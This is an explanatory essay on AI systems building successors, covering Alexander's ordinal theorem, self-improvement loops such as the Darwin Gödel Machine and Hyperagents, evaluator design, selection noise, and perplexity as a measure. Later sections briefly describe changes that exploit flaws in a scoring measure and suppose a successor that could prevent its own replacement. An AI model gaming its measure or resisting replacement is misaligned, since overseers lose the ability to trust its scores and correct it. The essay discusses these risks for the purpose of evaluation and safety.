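*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) proves a theorem that seems to rule out knowingly building a more intelligent successor. The paper ranks agents with ordinals, numbers for positions in an order that continue past the whole numbers. After all the whole numbers comes $\omega$, then $\omega+1$, $\omega+2$ and eventually $\omega \cdot 2$.

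Certain programs can stand for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints only programs that stand for ordinals stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all of theirs. So a program that prints a program for 0 stands for 1, and one that prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for $\omega$. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal larger than all those for which it knows a program and knows that the program stands for some ordinal.

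Alexander argues that reaching higher levels takes intelligence. An agent could keep writing programs for 3, 4, 5 and so on, but to reach $\omega$ it has to notice the pattern and find a way to express all of it at once. No machine can reach every level. A program that printed all the qualifying programs and nothing else would itself qualify, so it would have to print itself and stand for a number larger than its own, which is impossible.

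The theorem is that if agent X knows agent Y's code, and knows that everything Y knows is true, then X has a higher level than Y. The proof has three steps:

1. X uses Y's code to write a program, $P$, that prints every program Y knows to qualify.
2. X knows that Y is right about all of them, so X knows that $P$ qualifies as well.
3. $P$ stands for a larger number than any program Y knows to qualify, so X's level is higher than Y's.

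For example, if Y knows only the programs for whole numbers, its level is $\omega$. X can write a program that prints all of those programs, so X knows a program for $\omega$ and has a level of at least $\omega+1$. X can do this by reasoning about Y's code, without running it.

*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) applies the theorem to AI systems that design other AI systems. A parent that builds a child without help would normally know the child's code. If it also knows that the child is truthful, the child must have a lower level than the parent. A line of such parents and children must eventually end, because their levels are ordinals, which can't decrease forever. The line could still be extremely long, since a parent at level $\omega$ might have a child at level one billion.

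Choosing the child at random from several designs doesn't help, because the parent would have to know that every design was truthful, and each would then have a lower level than the parent. Alexander finds an exception when two parents each write part of the child's code and keep it secret from the other. Because neither knows the whole code, the child could have a higher level than both. But if one ancestor built both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child would still have a lower level than that ancestor. Secrecy also makes it harder for either parent to check what they have built.

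### How far the assumptions fit real agents

Alexander's agents know every logical consequence of what they know, and have unlimited time to work it out. In this sense, anyone who knows the rules of chess already knows the best move in every position. A child doesn't count as more intelligent for finding a proof in one second that would take its parent a million years. Alexander accepts that the child might be faster and better at solving practical problems. Most testers would call such a child more intelligent, and the theorem doesn't prevent a parent from building one or proving that it is faster.

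The parent also has to know that the child is truthful, not just think it very likely. Suppose the parent is 99 percent sure that an extra mathematical axiom is true and gives it to the child. If the axiom is true, the child may reach a higher level than the parent. The theorem allows this because the parent isn't certain that it has produced a superior.

The child might also learn things after the parent has built it. Alexander replies that the child will have made only a finite number of observations at any moment, so someone could tell the parent what they were. But this compares the child with a better-informed parent, and the child may still have overtaken the parent as it was before being told.

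Current language models don't meet the theorem's conditions. Their developers have the complete code and every parameter, but they can't know that everything a model asserts is true, because some of it is false. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how intelligent the next model can be. Even knowing all of a truthful program's code wouldn't make its designers better than it at timed tasks. Deep Blue's programmers could read all of its code, but it played better chess than they did.

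## Choosing successors by trial

The Gödel machine changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. The self-improving systems that people run today try the change and look at the score. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), begins with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. It then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a version of the agent from an archive, and that version edits its own code.
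2. It runs the new version on a set of programming tasks and records the score.
3. It adds the new version to the archive.

The system picks high-scoring versions more often, but it sometimes picks weaker ones, because a change that doesn't help at once may lead to one that does. The language model stays the same, and the changes affect the software around it, such as the instructions the model receives and the way it checks its work.

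Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this design is limited by its fixed, hand-written procedure for deciding where to look for improvements. This works for coding because getting better at programming also makes an agent better at editing itself, whereas getting better at writing poetry does not. Their system, DGM-H, can rewrite this procedure too.

Both systems ran for 80 rounds on Polyglot, a benchmark in which an agent must change existing code to follow a written instruction. They used 50 of the tasks to choose between versions.

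| System | Score on the 50 tasks | Score on the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 14.0% → 38.0% | 14.2% → 30.7% |
| DGM-H | 14.0% → 34.0% | 8.4% → 26.7% |

Much of the gain carried over to tasks that were not used to choose successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 points on the 50 tasks used for selection and 16.5 on the whole benchmark, while DGM-H gained 20 and 18.3.

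DGM-H also ran for 100 rounds on two other tasks. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a paper. Its score on new papers rose from 0 to 71 percent, but the rise is less impressive than it looks, because the first version scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format and tossing a coin would have scored about 50. A reviewing program that other researchers had built by hand scored 63.

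The other job was to write reward functions, formulas that rate a simulated four-legged robot's performance during training. DGM-H practised by writing formulas to make the robot walk. It then had to write one for a new goal, raising the robot's body as high as possible, and its score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. A formula that simply rewarded height scored 0.348.

The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of 0 on both jobs. When Zhang and colleagues adapted its procedure to each job by hand, it scored 59 percent for papers and 0.348 for the robot. DGM-H's lead over this adapted version could be due to chance. Choosing by score also mattered. When each new version of DGM-H replaced the last one regardless of its score, the median stayed at 0 for papers and reached only 0.116 for the robot.

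Skill at making improvements seems to carry over as well. Zhang and colleagues took versions from the paper and robot runs and had them build programs that grade solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. These versions made substantial progress in 50 rounds, while the original version's median result was 0. Zhang and colleagues say these results do not yet show that improvement can speed itself up without limit.

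No one needed to be as capable as the agents to score this work, because the scores came from software tests, real conference decisions, a physics simulator and grades that human experts had already given.

### How the measure limits the gain

The loop keeps whatever scores higher, so it can't select for anything the score leaves out. The score also becomes a poor guide once most versions get nearly full marks. Suppose a test has 50 questions, and version A gets 2 percent of questions like these wrong while version B gets 1 percent wrong. B makes half as many mistakes, but it will outscore A only about 47 percent of the time. They will tie 35 percent of the time, and A will win the rest.

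In *Who evaluates the evaluator* (July 2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report that long searches stalled when the evaluator stayed fixed, because all the strong candidates came to look about equally good. They therefore built the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which improves its evaluators as well as its agents.

The evaluator stays fixed between checkpoints so that candidates are judged by the same standard. At each checkpoint, rival evaluators score a set of real examples with known answers, and a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better. When this happens, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. In a control run that kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking. Rescoring candidates takes a lot of computation, so the checkpoints get further apart as the search goes on.

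The group tried this on writing research papers, with four AI reviewers as the final judges. A search with a fixed evaluator used 42.5 million tokens and produced a writer whose papers the reviewers accepted 21.8 percent of the time on average. A search with changing evaluators used about as many tokens and produced a writer with an average acceptance rate of 38.8 percent. Five times as much searching then added only 1.7 percentage points, so changing the evaluator seems to have raised the plateau without removing it.

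One of the four reviewers came from the new system's own search and might have favoured that system's writers. Without that reviewer, the result is still 42 percent against about 26. The reviewers' disagreement is a more serious problem. One accepted 86 percent of the best writer's papers and another accepted 5 percent, so it is hard to say how good the papers were.

The gains were smaller for mathematical proofs, which the group scored from 0 to 7. The fixed-evaluator search reached an average of 3.73. The new system did no better at first, but reached 4.33 after using about four times as many tokens. A hand-built program averaged only 4.07, but 55 percent of its proofs were fully correct, compared with 48.3 percent for the new system.

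The known answers stop the evaluators from drifting, but Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these answers also limit the evaluators to what the examples can measure.

### When the winner was lucky

A system that tries many changes will also pick some winners by luck. Suppose it makes 100 variants that are all equally good and would average 70 points on an endlessly long test. On a real test, luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives

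$$70 + 2.51 \times 2 \approx 75.$$

The winner looks about 5 points better than it is. With 2,000 variants, the error would be nearly 7 points.

Choosing the top scorer is still worthwhile if some variants really are better. If their true abilities have a standard deviation of 1 point, the top scorer among 100 variants will score about 5.6 points above average, and its true ability will be about 1.1 points above average.

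Retesting the winner on new questions corrects the error, just as retesting corrects an examinee's best score over many tests. In the example with equal variants, the winner will average 70 on the new questions. Its new score and the current version's score are both noisy, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If the tester accepts the winner only when it leads by at least 4.7 points, the tester will accept an equally good variant about 5 percent of the time. Making the test four times as long halves the noise, so the tester can then accept a lead of about 2.3 points with the same risk.

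The new questions stay fresh only if the tester doesn't keep using them to choose successors. Zhang and colleagues set aside tasks for the final scores only. As another safeguard, Iacob and colleagues choose evaluators by comparing their lowest plausible accuracy instead of their raw scores. An evaluator that gets 20 examples out of 25 right scores 80 percent, but its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 67 percent. One that gets 304 out of 400 right scores 76 percent but is probably at least 72 percent accurate, so it is the safer choice.

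Fresh questions can't correct a flawed measure. Iacob and colleagues found that AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers at up to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. A writer that exploits this preference will do just as well on new topics, because the same reviewer will mark those papers too. The group countered the bias by rewarding the next reviewer for catching AI-written papers that the previous one had accepted. They could do this because they knew which papers were AI-written and had noticed the bias. A tester is less likely to notice a fault that it shares with its evaluator.

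### Predicting unseen text

Some measures don't depend on a reviewer's preferences. Language models first learn by predicting the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. A tester can then measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen by comparing its predictions with the actual next tokens.

The usual measure is log-perplexity, or loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. The tester looks up the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

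$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent, its loss is $(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3 \approx 0.77$. A lower loss is better. Like the Brier score for forecasts, the loss rewards a model for giving the probabilities it actually has. A tester can use it on a model that predicts far better than the tester does.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a measure that AI developers could share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that many seemingly separate AI techniques are ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4,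 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

METR's analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the ratio could be from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

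Two broad indexes of ability, Epoch AI's and METR's own, show no matching change. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length, and that improving this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the sudden fall in loss. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, on this account, and the delayed gains then arrived together. Both explanations could be right, since the first concerns the indexes and the second concerns the loss.

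Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with a more general objection. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning. In this stage, developers reward a model for doing well at tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists losses for four OpenAI models next to their scores on Anthropic's index of overall ability:

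| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but their ability scores differ by 22 points. A tester who chose by prediction loss alone would have picked GPT-4.5 over o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

The gap also appears in other models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. So progress would have continued at about half the pace even if loss had stopped falling. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages or other text instead of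 code, which is some evidence that OpenAI's figures reflect more than a greater focus on code.

Loss can also make an able model look bad. In Ivanov's example, a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing it, however able the model was. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that differences in how ordinary models split text into tokens also affect their loss. Loss is most useful to a tester comparing two models that one developer built in much the same way, because the model with the lower loss is then probably a better starting point for later training.

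### AI systems doing AI research

A more direct test of whether an AI system could build a better successor is to give it the work that this requires. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

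| Task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If an agent had to do every part of the job, the parts it does worst would hold it back.

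These are OpenAI's estimates of its own agents, and the task lengths are estimates too. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the figures understate the improvement if researchers give agents harder work as they come to trust them, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents tend to fail.

The people who judge this work are probably still more able than the agents in the ways that matter most. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It also said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such work is easier to check than that of a researcher who chooses the questions.

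A tester could measure how well a system chooses what to investigate by comparing its experiments with those of human experts. Suppose a system and 20 experts design experiments for the same open-ended research tasks, one coding agent runs all the experiments, and the system matches the best expert's result on each task with half the computing power. The best of 20 results would probably be partly due to luck, so this comparison would understate the system's lead over a typical expert.

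If the experts judged the system's plans by what they would try themselves, they might reject the ideas that put it ahead. Comparing results and computing power would avoid this, provided the tasks reward the right results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

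### What "reliably" can mean

A system that improves itself by trial can't guarantee that every change will help. It can still be reliable, meaning that a high share of the changes it accepts are real improvements and the tester can find and reverse the others.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, of which 100 are real improvements. A test passes 80 percent of the real improvements and 5 percent of the rest. That means 80 real improvements and 45 other changes pass, so 64 percent of the changes that pass are real improvements. If the tester runs these changes through a second test with fresh questions and the same error rates, 64 real improvements and about 2 others remain, and the share rises to 97 percent.

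Now suppose that 30 of the 900 other changes exploit a flaw in the measure and pass every time. After two tests, only about 67 percent of the accepted changes are real. A third test lowers the share to 63 percent, because it rejects more real improvements but none of the 30. To find those 30, the tester needs a different measure, such as a simulator, a reviewer with different biases or results from actual use.

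Reversing a mistake is easy in the experiments so far, because the archive keeps earlier versions, and Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments in isolated environments under human oversight. It would be harder if the successor were already doing important work or could prevent its own replacement. A tester can reduce this risk by keeping the old version running and giving the successor more responsibility in stages. Some faults will still take a long time to appear, and by then later changes may depend on them. The tester may have to go back several versions and lose real improvements.
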